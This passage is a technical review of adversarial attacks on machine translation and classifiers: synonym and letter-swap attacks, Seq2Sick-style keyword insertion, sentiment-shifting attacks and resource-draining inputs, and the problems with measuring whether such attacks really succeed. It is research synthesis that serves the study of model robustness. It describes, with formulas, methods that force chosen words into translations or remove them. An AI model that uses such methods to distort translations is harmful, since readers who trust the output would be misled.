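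The victim is often someone other than the person reading the output. *Chatter Attack* (2026) considers a competitor who floods a provider with expensive requests, which costs the provider money and slows the service for everyone else. It also considers users who pay for long outputs caused by hostile text in a document they submitted. Ordinary classifiers return a label of fixed size, so an attacker can't make their output longer, but can still increase their energy use. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* cites 2021 work by Shumailov and colleagues, who designed images that activate more of a classifier's network, so the hardware can skip fewer calculations.

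### Classifiers whose labels change

Even a classifier's output isn't always one label from a fixed list. Some classifiers assign several labels to the same text, and a language model asked to choose from a list may answer with a word that isn't on it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied both cases in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, mainly with texts labeled by emotion or sentiment.

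For texts with several labels, they replaced the usual success rate with a graded one. If Y is the set of labels for the original text and Y′ the set for the altered text, the score is the share of original labels that the attack removes:

1 − (number of labels in both Y and Y′) / (number of labels in Y)

If the labels change from "joy, surprise, love" to "joy, anger", the score is 2/3. If the classifier keeps all three and adds "anger", the score is 0, although the added label could matter a good deal to someone who filters out angry messages. For language models, the attack succeeds if the new label differs from the old one. Taken literally, this counts a change from "joy" to "happy" as a success, though it is no more of an error than replacing "the" with "a" in a translation.

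Their attack handles the shifting labels by grouping them. It submits 50 texts to the system, collects the labels and sorts the texts into three clusters. It then trains a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker can inspect, to predict the cluster. The attack replaces words with synonyms to push a text toward the cluster farthest from its meaning, then tries the result on the real system. Against GPT-4.1, on Twitter messages labeled by emotion, the attack worked on 50.3% of texts with one attempt and on 75.2% when one success in five attempts was enough.

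Wang and colleagues also applied the method to translation, which they describe as classification with infinitely many labels. They measured success by the relative drop in BLEU rather than by counting changed labels, so a fall from 40 to 20 would score 0.5. With five attempts per sentence, the drop was 0.64 for English to Chinese on Alibaba's translation service and 0.27 for English to French on Google's. The 0.64 is the size of the drop itself, although the paper's abstract presents it as the margin over earlier attacks. An older attack reached the same figure on the same service.

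## When does a changed translation count as an error?

A small edit to a film review usually doesn't change its correct label. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" doesn't turn praise into criticism, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. The correct translation of a sentence changes much more easily, because any edit that alters a name, a number, a tense or a shade of meaning also alters the translation. A model that translates the edited sentence correctly will then produce a different output.

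*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an earlier attack, which changed a sentence about two men playing on a street corner to say that they were playing frisbee in the park. The German translation changed correctly to match, so the attack revealed nothing about the model. In a valid adversarial example, the translation has to be wrong for the altered sentence, not just different from the original translation.

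The usual scores can't distinguish errors from correct changes in a translation, because researchers normally have a reference translation only for the original sentence. Suppose a model's 12-word translation matches its reference exactly. An attacker then changes two words of the source so that the fourth and eighth words of the correct translation change, and the model translates the new sentence perfectly. Its output shares 10 of 12 single words, 7 of 11 pairs, 4 of 10 triples and 1 of 9 four-word sequences with the old reference, so BLEU falls from 100 to 39. Some studies count an attack as successful if it halves the BLEU score, so they would count this one even though the model made no error.

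### Comparing the damage to the source and the translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack should preserve meaning in the source sentence and destroy it in the translation. They turned this into a formula. Let x be the original sentence, x′ the altered one, y the reference translation and f the translation model, and let s be a similarity score between 0 and 1. The relative decrease in the quality of the translation is

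d = (s(y, f(x)) − s(y, f(x′))) / s(y, f(x)),

or 0 if the translation hasn't become worse. The success of the attack is

S = s(x, x′) + d.

If the altered source has a similarity of 0.90 to the original, and the translation's similarity to the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.45, then d is 0.25 and S is 1.15. The threshold is 1 because S > 1 means that d > 1 − s(x, x′), so the translation has lost more similarity than the source has. When a model faithfully translates a sentence whose meaning has changed, both sides lose a similar amount and S should stay near 1.

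Michel and colleagues tried this out on a white-box attack that replaces three words. The attack uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would reduce the probability of the reference translation's words, and picks the most damaging one. In the first version, any word in the vocabulary can serve as a replacement. The second allows only the word's 10 nearest neighbors in the translation model's embedding space. The third swaps letters inside a word to produce a misspelling that isn't in the model's vocabulary. These are the results for a French-to-English model built on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, with chrF as the similarity score:

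| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative decrease | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Of the three attacks, the unrestricted one damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source just as much, as one would expect if the model had translated the altered sentences faithfully. In one example, it replaced the first word of the French for "Why do this?" with the word for "building". The nearest-neighbor version replaced the same word with "interrogate", which is related to asking why but doesn't mean the same thing. Swapping letters did slightly less damage to the translation than the unrestricted attack and left the source much closer to the original.

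The pattern holds beyond this one model. Across 12 combinations of language pair, network type and vocabulary, letter swaps scored above 1 in all 12, the unrestricted attack in one, and the nearest-neighbor attack in none. Letter swaps had an advantage partly because word-based models treat every misspelling as an unknown word. The relative decrease from letter swaps was 0.236 for a word-based French-to-English LSTM and 0.198 for one that used pieces of words.

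### How well the scores match human judgment

The reliability of S depends on the similarity score used to calculate it. To choose a score, Michel and colleagues asked French and English speakers to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meanings) to 5 (the same meaning, with both sentences well formed). The French pairs consisted of 900 original and altered source sentences. The 1,200 English pairs compared reference translations with the model's output. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table shows each automatic score's correlation with these ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The METEOR score gives credit for synonyms and related word forms.

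| Score | Correlation, French sources | Correlation, English translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

They preferred chrF because it followed the ratings most closely, although its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. It also needs no dictionary of synonyms, so it works in any language. Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF score above 78. In the French-to-English test, only the letter swaps had an average score above 78.

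Even so, a correlation of 0.586 leaves about two thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained. For letter swaps alone, the correlation was 0.383, so chrF was least reliable for the attack that performed best. Counting letters can also miss an error. In one example, the attack misspelled two words in the French for "It was in July 1969", and the English translation lost the month. The relative decrease in chrF was 0, probably because the translation after the attack began with "This is", like the reference, while the original translation began with "This was".

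### Attacks that aim for any worse translation

In 2018, before anyone had defined a valid attack, Belinkov and Bisk's *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* tested models on typos and other errors. According to Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, its conclusion that translation models are highly sensitive to noise became conventional wisdom and led to many attempts to make them more robust. Adding such noise requires no access to the model. It also largely avoids the problem with reference translations, because readers can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be, so the original translation is still correct.

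Later attacks searched for the most harmful changes. Zou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent reads a sentence from left to right and keeps each word or piece of a word or replaces it with a close neighbor. During training, it is rewarded for lowering the translation's BLEU score. A separate network, the discriminator, checks whether the altered source still matches the reference translation and can end the attempt early if they don't match. After training, the agent needs neither reference translations nor the translation model's gradients.

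The next table compares the agent with a version of Michel and colleagues' gradient search and with random character noise. All three attacked a Chinese-to-English model that had a BLEU score of 44.06 before the attacks. The values of S come from applying Michel and colleagues' formula to the published results, using character-level BLEU as the source similarity. Human raters compared the altered source with the original on the same scale from 0 to 5.

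| Attack | BLEU after attack | Source similarity | S | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in 20% of tokens | 34.44 | 0.892 | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| Gradient search, 20% of tokens | 35.52 | 0.823 | 1.02 | 3.88 |
| Learned agent | 35.48 | 0.807 | 1.00 | 3.79 |

Random noise has the highest S and by far the lowest human rating. The noisy sentences get a high similarity score because it is based on characters shared with the originals, but people thought most of the meaning was gone. An S above 1 therefore doesn't prove that an attack is valid, which is why Zou and colleagues excluded random noise from their comparison.

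The agent did almost as much damage as the gradient search and got a slightly lower human rating, so its main advantage is speed. A rating of 3.79 falls between "the key information is the same but the details differ" and "meaning is essentially equal", so some of the drop in BLEU probably comes from correct translations of altered details. Other changed translations are clearly errors. In a sentence about suspects held by the Yemeni authorities, the agent replaced a Chinese suffix for people with another that has the same meaning, and the English translation said that "the victim" was in detention.

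*TransFool*, by Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), is a white-box attack that tries to keep the altered sentence fluent. It looks for the sentence that minimizes

L = L_adv + 20 · L_sim + 1.8 · L_LM.

The first term falls as the words of the reference translation become less likely. The second grows as the new words move away from the original ones, and the third grows as the sentence becomes less natural, as measured by a language model. At each step, the attack shifts the embeddings of all the words in the direction that lowers L, then replaces each shifted embedding with the nearest real word or piece of a word, which is usually the original one. The attack measures nearness with a language model's embeddings, which capture similarity of meaning better than the translation model's own. The search stops when the BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value, or after 500 steps.

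The attack at least halved BLEU for 57.5% to 73.8% of sentences, depending on the language pair and model, while the nearest-neighbor attack did so for 27% to 39%. But average chrF fell by only 22% to 31%. As in the invented 12-word sentence, a few scattered changes can break up most of the four-word sequences that BLEU counts while leaving most runs of letters intact.

One of TransFool's examples contains both a legitimate change and an error. The attack changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence about which place was most eager to take part in an experiment with 5,000 drivers. The French translation correctly named Quebec, but it also left out the words "the most eager is". BLEU penalizes both changes, although only the omission is an error. Changing the place name also changed the meaning of the original sentence, even though the altered sentences in the experiments averaged 0.83 to 0.90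 on the measure of semantic similarity.

To separate the two effects, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated sentences into French and back into English, then compared each result with the sentence they started from. This removes the need for a reference translation, because a correct round trip should return "Quebec" if the source contained "Quebec". On BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, the original sentences scored 0.81 and the altered ones 0.73. The attack did make translation worse, but by much less than the fall in BLEU suggests. The model that translates back into English can also make errors, so the test doesn't completely isolate the first model.

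### Translations unrelated to the source

The problem of validity almost disappears when a small change causes a hallucination, a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Zou and colleagues began with a Chinese headline that a model had correctly translated as "suicide bombing in jerusalem". They removed one character from the two-character word for "bombing", leaving a character that also means "bombing". The model then produced "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe", which no reading of the altered headline would justify.

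In another case from Michel and colleagues, letter errors in three words of a French sentence about lawsuits reduced its translation to two dots and the French words "de plus" (S = 1.65). A reader will realize that something has gone wrong here, whereas the false claim about eastern Europe at least resembles English. Peters and Martins found that more recent models keep producing fluent English even when most words of a French source contain errors and the translation has become less accurate, so fluency gives a reader little warning of mistakes.

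### Attacks on the class or sentiment of a translation

Some researchers have avoided the problem with references by assigning the translation a label, such as positive or negative. If an English review is negative and its French translation is positive, the model has almost certainly made an error, even if there is no reference translation to compare. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) describes ACT, an attack that uses word-substitution methods such as TextFooler but tries to change the label a classifier gives to the translation.

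An attack can also fool the classifier that labels the translation, rather than the translator. One test used the review "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". When ACT replaced "desperate" with "upsetting", the model mistranslated the review into French that means "light and moving, endless". An ordinary version of TextFooler also replaced "bleak" with "melancholy". The French translation was then accurate, but the classifier wrongly labeled it positive.

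ACT uses two stopping rules to distinguish these cases. The first requires the new translation to have a BLEU score below 40 against the original translation, which means the translation must have changed a great deal. The second requires the logit of some wrong class to exceed that of the correct class by more than 2, which rules out texts that barely cross the classifier's boundary. ACT also uses the similarity of the two translations to rank words for replacement. A second classifier, which plays no part in the attack, is used to check whether the label has really changed.

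The table shows the effect of the stopping rules on English-to-French translations of short film reviews:

| Stopping rule | Success according to the second classifier | BLEU between the two translations |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of label | 28.1% | 58.2 |
| Large difference in logits | 37.7% | 52.2 |
| Very different translation | 36.2% | 31.9 |
| Both of the last two | 40.2% | 29.7 |

Stricter rules raise the success rate because an attack that stops at the first change of label has often fooled only the first classifier, not the second. TransFool is good at lowering BLEU, but it changed the label of only 10.2% of the same reviews. On news articles sorted into four topics, ACT's success rate was 22.8%.

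To check these results, French speakers labeled the sentiment of 80 translations from successful attacks. The paper reports 71.3% agreement between their labels and "the ground-truth labels (in the dataset)", but concludes that most translations had the sentiment that the classifier predicted. In a successful attack those two labels are opposites, so the two statements can't both be right. If the 71.3% refers to the classifier's labels, the sentiment really changed in about 29% of reviews rather than 40%. If it refers to the ground-truth labels, as written, the sentiment changed in about 12%.

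Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, studied a subtler attack that aims to make a translation sound more positive or negative. A seller might want foreign customers to read an exaggerated version of a product review. The attack deletes each source word in turn, measures how much the translation's sentiment changes, and replaces the most influential words with synonyms. The edited source must keep its original sentiment and still read reasonably naturally.

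They tested this on systems that Facebook researchers had entered in a 2019 translation competition. At the strongest settings, the share of translations with the desired sentiment rose by more than 30% for German to English, compared with less than 20% for Russian to English. In a German report about an own goal, the attack raised the predicted probability of positive sentiment from 8% to 61%. The new translation was still a fair account of the match but omitted the word "unluckily", which BLEU would count as one missing word among many.

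Human annotators agreed with the sentiment classifier on 89% of the attacked German-to-English translations, compared with 93% of ordinary ones. For Russian to English, the figures were 87% and 92%. This is good evidence that the attack mainly affected the translator. The annotators also found that the source sentences had kept their sentiment in 96% to 100% of cases. The evidence that people can't spot the altered sources is weaker. Three volunteers did no better than chance, but they relied partly on machine translations of the German and Russian sentences. The altered football report contains a noun with the wrong article, which a German speaker would probably notice.

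Judging a translation by its topic or sentiment label makes success easy to define again, but it misses many errors, such as a wrong date or dose, because they can leave the label unchanged. ACT and the sentiment attack measure one kind of harm well, but they can't show how often a model makes other serious mistakes.

### Are translation models only slightly vulnerable?

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) came to a much more reassuring conclusion, as their title announces: *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked English-to-Russian systems and found them "only slightly vulnerable". Their main measure was

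gap = s(x, x′) − s(f(x), f(x′)),

the similarity of the two source sentences minus the similarity of their two translations. A gap of 0 means that the translation changed as much as the source did. These are the gaps for the best settings of three attacks. One predicts the BLEU score from the model's internal state and tries to lower it, another replaces words or pieces of words by following the gradient, and the last simulates typing errors and scrambled text.

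| Similarity score | Predicted BLEU | Gradient | Simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase similarity | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BertScore | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The last two scores compare embeddings rather than matching words or letters, and they show almost no gap. Whether a changed translation counts as an error therefore depends heavily on the score. Overlap scores may overstate harmless differences in wording, or embeddings may be too coarse to reflect a wrong number or name. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and the experiments didn't include human ratings.

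Burnyshev and colleagues disagree with Michel and colleagues less than it seems. Adding 1 to the gap gives nearly the same quantity as S, except that it compares the new translation with the old one instead of with a reference. With chrF, the simulated errors would therefore score about 1.25, higher than the 1.10 for letter swaps in the earlier study. Both studies found that changing letters was the strongest attack. Michel and colleagues treated a value above 1 as a success, whereas Burnyshev and colleagues judged the damage small compared with the collapse in accuracy of image and text classifiers under attack. That comparison is loose, because accuracy counts outright errors, while the gap is an average difference in similarity.

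The contrast with TransFool has more to do with how success is measured. TransFool's success rate is the share of sentences whose BLEU score at least halves, with no deduction for changes to the source. The gap deducts for those changes and averages over all sentences, so an attack could halve BLEU for most sentences and still have a small gap if it changed the source a lot. Burnyshev and colleagues also didn't test TransFool, and their own word-level attacks may have been weaker. In one of their examples, the gradient attack turned "gallon" into a nonsense word resembling "hormone", and the model translated it as "hormone", which is hard to count as the model's error.

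### How well do newer systems cope with errors?

Most of these attacks targeted models from 2023 or earlier, many of them small models for a single language pair. Peters and Martins compared such models, from the OPUS collection, with three larger and more general ones: NLLB, a translation model that covers 202 languages; Tower, a language model adapted for translation; and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI. On clean English-to-French text, the four scored within about one point of each other on COMET, the learned score used as a proxy for human judgment.

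The researchers then introduced errors into between 10% and 100% of the words in each source sentence. They gave COMET the clean source, so a system earned credit for translating what the writer had meant. They fitted a straight line to the decline in the score. Its slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error:

| English to French | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Wrong key |
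|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

If one word in ten has two letters swapped, the line implies a loss of about 7 points for OPUS and less than half a point for GPT-3.5. None of the newer open models was trained with methods designed to make it robust. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because one multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters did almost as badly as OPUS, while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB came close to the 3.3-billion-parameter version in the table. The improvement also varies by language. For swapped letters in Korean-to-English translation, GPT-3.5's slope was −20.9, similar to NLLB's.

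More recent tests suggest that typos still matter, though the tests provide less evidence about translation into major languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos lowered performance across all the model families it tested. With a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models did nearly as well as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their performance fell more on problems that required reasoning. Translation is closer to the first task because it mostly requires recovering the intended words, but these results are only indirect evidence about translation.

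*Lius* (2026) describes a translation model for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia with little training data. In a few examples, the model still conveyed the meaning of misspelled words, but when the researchers deleted words from the source, it sometimes added unrelated ones. Deleting a word changes the correct translation, but the unrelated additions are still errors. The examples are too few to show how often this happens.

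Random errors are also a much easier test than an attack. Suppose that 1 of the 100 possible typos in a sentence causes a serious mistranslation. A test that picks one typo at random will find it 1% of the time, while an attacker who can try all 100 will always find it. The strong results for GPT-3.5 therefore show that ordinary typing errors have become a smaller problem, but they don't show that the model would withstand a deliberate search. Wang and colleagues' 2025 synonym attack lowered BLEU on Alibaba's and Google's services, although some of that drop may not reflect translation errors, since a substituted word can change the correct translation.

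## How can an attacker force a word into a translation, or remove one?

In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" into "attack them", and the mistake led to a wrongful arrest. The system had accidentally confused an Arabic word with another that differs from it by one character. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) cite this case in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* and argue that "fish bicycle" would have been just as wrong but much less harmful. Because some errors do more harm than others, a targeted attacker looks for an edit that produces one particular error.

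The target t is now a word instead of a label. The attacker wants t to appear either somewhere in the translation (t ∈ f(x′)) or nowhere in it (t ∉ f(x′)). Leaving the position open makes insertion easier and removal harder. In a 20-word translation, a word the attacker wants to insert has to score higher than all other words at only one of the 20 positions, but a word the attacker wants to remove has to be outscored at all 20.

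### Changing letters to change a word

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked models that translate French, German and Czech talks into English and read the source text letter by letter. Their attack can replace, insert or delete a character, or swap two neighboring ones. It judges each edit by the model's loss for a word t,

J(x, t) = −log P(t),

which is high when the model considers t unlikely. To remove a word, the attack looks for edits that raise its loss. To replace it with another word, the attack lowers the loss of the replacement.

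Trying every possible edit would take thousands of queries, so the attack estimates their effects from the gradient. The estimated change in loss from replacing character a with character b is

∂J/∂b − ∂J/∂a.

If the two derivatives are 0.7 and −0.4 (invented figures), the replacement should raise the loss by about 1.1. One gradient calculation is enough to rank all the possible edits. The estimates are rough, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between predicted and actual changes in a test on German sentences. To remove a word, the attack makes the best edit, recalculates the gradient and repeats. To replace a word, which is harder, it uses beam search, keeping the five best versions at each step. In both cases, it may change at most 20% of the characters.

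An attack that reduces the whole translation to nonsense would also remove the chosen word, so Ebrahimi and colleagues compare each result with a perfect attack that changes only that word. If T is the original translation, T_adv the one after the attack and T_perfect the one after a perfect attack, the attack succeeds when

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_perfect) ≥ α.

Suppose the translation has 12 words and the attacker wants to change the eighth. A perfect attack changes only that word and leaves a BLEU score of 73 against the original translation. An attack that also changes the fourth word leaves a score of 39, which is 0.53 of the perfect attack's score. This second attack succeeds if the threshold α is 0.5 and fails if α is 0.6.

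Access to the gradients is a large advantage in a targeted attack. To remove a word from the translation of a French sentence, the white-box attack changed 1.9 characters on average, while an attack that made the same kinds of edits at random changed 7.7. The advantage almost disappears when the attacker only wants to make the translation worse. On German text, swapping letters at random lowered BLEU to 4.74, slightly further than the 4.94 reached by choosing the swaps with gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that untargeted tests are a poor way to compare attacks on such brittle models.

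Replacing a word was much harder than removing one. An attacker could choose any of the 49,000 to 69,000 words in the English vocabularies, and most of them are very unlikely in a given sentence. The researchers therefore varied the difficulty by having the attacker force the word that the model ranked nth most likely at the original word's position. The success rate for the 100th most likely word was less than a tenth of the rate for the second most likely.

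In one successful attack, misspelling the German word for a female feminist changed "feminist" to "ruin" and left the rest of the English translation intact. Another attack changed "competition" to "throwaway", but it turned the German word into an indecipherable string of letters. A reader would no longer take the altered sentence to mean the same thing, so this isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. The models were also weak even without an attack. One translated the German for "violin maker" as "wizard maker".

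Ebrahimi and colleagues rejected any edit that produced another word in the model's vocabulary, to avoid counting a correct translation as a successful attack. For example, if an attacker changes "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), a translation containing "nude" is correct.

### How Seq2Sick places a keyword

Seq2Sick, the 2020 attack by Cheng and colleagues, replaces whole words. Take their German example, in which the attacker wants "verhaftet" (arrests) to appear in a sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. These invented logits cover the first three words of the translation:

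| Position | Most likely word | Its logit | Logit of "verhaftet" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polizist | 9.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | hilft | 7.2 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | Demonstranten | 8.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

The gap is the lead that the keyword has to overcome. Seq2Sick's loss for one keyword is the smallest gap at any position, with a lower limit of −ε:

L = min over positions of max(−ε, highest logit of any other word − logit of the keyword).

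Here L is 2.1, so the attack concentrates on the second position, where "verhaftet" would replace "hilft". If an edit to the English sentence raises the logit of "verhaftet" to 7.5 and lowers that of "hilft" to 6.9, the gap becomes −0.6 and the keyword has the higher logit. With ε set to 0.5, the loss cannot fall below −0.5, so increasing the keyword's lead does not reduce it further. This kind of formula is called a hinge loss.

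For several keywords, Seq2Sick adds up their losses, which can push two keywords toward the same position. This would happen if "verhaftet" and "Hund" (dog) both had their smallest gap at the second position, which can hold only one of them. Seq2Sick therefore checks whether a keyword is already the most likely word at a position. If so, it sets the loss there to infinity for the remaining keywords, so the attack has to place them elsewhere.

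To reduce this loss, the attack moves the embeddings of the English words along the gradient, then converts them back to real words. Cheng and colleagues first tried running the whole search in the continuous embedding space and picking the nearest words at the end. In a test on 100 texts with a summarization model, this never produced the keywords. Seq2Sick instead projects back to the nearest real words after every step, so each step starts from a sentence made of real words. An additional penalty steers the search away from regions where the nearest word is far away.

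The attack also has to limit the number of words it changes. A common penalty on the size of a change is the sum of squares, which favors many small edits. Moving one embedding by a distance of 2 gives a penalty of 4, while moving four embeddings by 0.5 each gives only 4 × 0.25 = 1. Seq2Sick uses the group lasso, which treats all the numbers in a word's embedding as one group and adds up the unsquared distances, so both options have a penalty of 2. At each step, the method also shortens every move by a fixed amount and cancels any move shorter than that, which leaves most words unchanged. If the amount is 0.6, the four small moves disappear and the large one shrinks to 1.4.

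With δᵢ as the change to the embedding xᵢ of word i, the full objective is to minimize

L + λ₁ · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ · Σ (distance from xᵢ + δᵢ to the nearest real word),

where every xᵢ + δᵢ must be a real word after projection.

This objective does not prevent the attack from putting the keyword's English equivalent in the source. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the keywords were "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits), and the original sentence described two men in swim trunks jumping on a beach. The altered sentence contained the word "dog", so the German translation included "Hund". It also included "sitzt", which was a real error because no one in the altered sentence was sitting. Cheng and colleagues count the example as a success for both keywords.

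Cheng and colleagues report that an online sentiment service classified only 2.2% of 500 texts from the summarization test differently after they were altered, which they present as evidence that the texts kept their meaning. Sentiment is a weak check, though, because replacing swim trunks with a dog can change what a sentence means without making it more positive or negative. The attack does less well on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. On one set of news texts, perplexity rose from 102 to 160 with one target keyword and to 352 with two.

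### Attacking the easiest position

Sadrizadeh and colleagues tried to keep the altered sentence closer to the original in their 2023 attack. Like Seq2Sick, it picks the position where the gap is smallest. It then minimizes

−log P(keyword at that position) + α · (average cosine distance between the original and altered words).

The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives the keyword a higher probability. The second is zero for every unchanged word and grows as replacements become less related to the originals. Like TransFool, the attack calculates this second term with the embeddings of a language model, in this case GPT-2. It begins with α = 10, which strongly discourages changes. If that fails, it tries 4 and then 1, so the sentences that are hardest to attack change the most.

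The experiments used 1,000 news sentences for each language pair and Marian models, a family of freely available transformers. Besides the keyword "war", the researchers tested words ranked second, 10th and 100th at the chosen position. These are the success rates:

| Keyword | English–French, new attack | English–French, Seq2Sick | English–German, new attack | English–German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
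| "war" | 99.29% | 86.68% | 83.84% | 27.41% |
| 2nd most likely word | 76.13% | 69.26% | 78.60% | 68.66% |
| 10th most likely word | 80.84% | 63.93% | 75.25% | 61.71% |
| 100th most likely word | 85.50% | 61.87% | 80.83% | 62.58% |

The new attack did better in every comparison and was faster, taking 8.2 seconds to insert the French word for "war", compared with 38.4 for Seq2Sick. It inserted the 100th most likely word more often than the second, whereas the letter-based attack's success rate fell by more than a factor of ten over the same range. However, the two studies define success differently. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the rest of the translation to stay largely intact, while the newer study required only that the keyword appear. The new attack also changed the original sentences more when inserting less likely words. In the English–French test, the similarity between the original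 and altered sentences fell from 0.91 for the second most likely word to 0.84 for the 100th.

### When the keyword is a correct translation

A keyword count can be misleading, as the paper's own example shows. In the original sentence, a politician wants a guarantee that no money from a "rescue package" will go on additional bureaucracy. The French translation called the package a "plan", and the target keyword was "programme". Seq2Sick replaced "package" with "Programs", and the French then referred to "programmes de sauvetage" (rescue programs). The keyword appeared because the model translated the altered sentence correctly.

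The attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues left "rescue package" alone and changed "bureaucracy" to a clipped form of "workforce". The French then contained "programme de sauvetage", although the English source had no word for "program". This attack is more convincing, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues present it as subtler. But "programme de sauvetage" is also a fair translation of "rescue package", so it would hardly mislead a French reader about the package. The second most likely word is often a reasonable alternative to the first, so forcing it into a translation is easy and fairly harmless.

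In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined how often keyword attacks like Seq2Sick's succeed. Researchers had counted an error whenever the keyword was missing from the original reference and present in the new output. Wu, Liu and colleagues trace the problem with this method to what they call the label-preserving assumption, which is that the original reference still applies after the source changes. The same assumption affects removal attacks, because deleting "working" from the source will usually remove its Chinese translation from the output even when the model translates correctly.

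Wu and colleagues attacked an English-to-Chinese transformer on 1,418 news sentences and checked the successful attacks with a bilingual dictionary. They counted an insertion as invalid if the altered source contained an English translation of the keyword and the original source didn't. They counted a removal as invalid if the attack had taken an English translation of the keyword out of the source. The attacks included Targeted Flips, from 2020, and a version of TextFooler that ranks words by gradients. As a baseline, they replaced 30% of the source at random.

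| Aim | Attack | Reported success | Invalid share of successes | Success without invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| Insert a word | TextFooler with gradients | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler with gradients | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

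The last column is this report's own calculation. For Seq2Sick, it is 59.17% × (1 − 0.4422) = 33.0%. This assumes that the invalid share refers to successful attacks only, which is how Wu and colleagues use the term "adversarial example", and that the dictionary identifies the invalid cases correctly. The true figure could be somewhat lower if the dictionary missed some invalid cases, for instance because the attack introduced an unlisted synonym. It could be somewhat higher if the dictionary rejected real errors, because the English word that the attack added can translate to the keyword, but not in that context.

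The weakness of the old measure is clearest with random replacement, which "removed" the chosen word more often than Targeted Flips did, even though it doesn't search for the model's mistakes. It never inserted the chosen word, as expected when only one word out of tens of thousands counts as a success.

An attack on a translation model is more likely than an attack on a classifier to change the correct answer by accident. The surest way to get "Hund" into a German translation is to write "dog" in the English source, and a gradient-based search may well do this. Such an edit would lower the S score by Michel and colleagues somewhat, but that score measures similarity between whole sentences and can't show whether the keyword is an error.

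The 99.29% for Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attack is the rate at which the French word appeared. The rate of mistranslation could be lower, but neither study gives a corrected figure. Sadrizadeh and colleagues didn't report how many of their altered sentences contained the English word "war", and Wu and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because its cross-entropy loss suited their setting less well than a hinge loss.

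### A stricter test

Wu and colleagues proposed a test in which the attacker may change any word in the source except a protected one, such as "working". The attack succeeds if the output contains no correct translation of the protected word, which should still appear because the word is still in the source.

The correct translation of a word can depend on context. For the English word "work", Chinese uses one word for a person working at a job and another for something having an effect. If an edit changes the subject of the sentence, the model may rightly switch from one to the other. The test therefore requires that the output contain none of the translations the dictionary lists for the protected word. The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, because a word in a nonsensical sentence has no clear translation.

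This test needs no reference translation, so researchers can run it on any English text. But it covers only removal. Inserting a word such as "war" is a different task, and the success rate for one is weak evidence of the success rate for the other.

The paper also introduces an attack for this setting, the Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack (TWGA). At each step of the translation, it compares the logit of every token h from the protected word's translations with the highest logit of any other token:

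loss = Σ over h of max(logit of h − highest other logit + μ, 0).

As an example with invented figures, if the translation the attacker wants to remove has a logit of 7.0, the best alternative has 6.2 and the margin μ is 0.5, the loss is 1.3. If the first logit falls to 5.6, the loss is 0 because the alternative now leads by more than the margin. TWGA adds up these losses over all the steps because the unwanted translation could reappear at any of them. Seq2Sick could take the minimum because a keyword has to appear in only one position.

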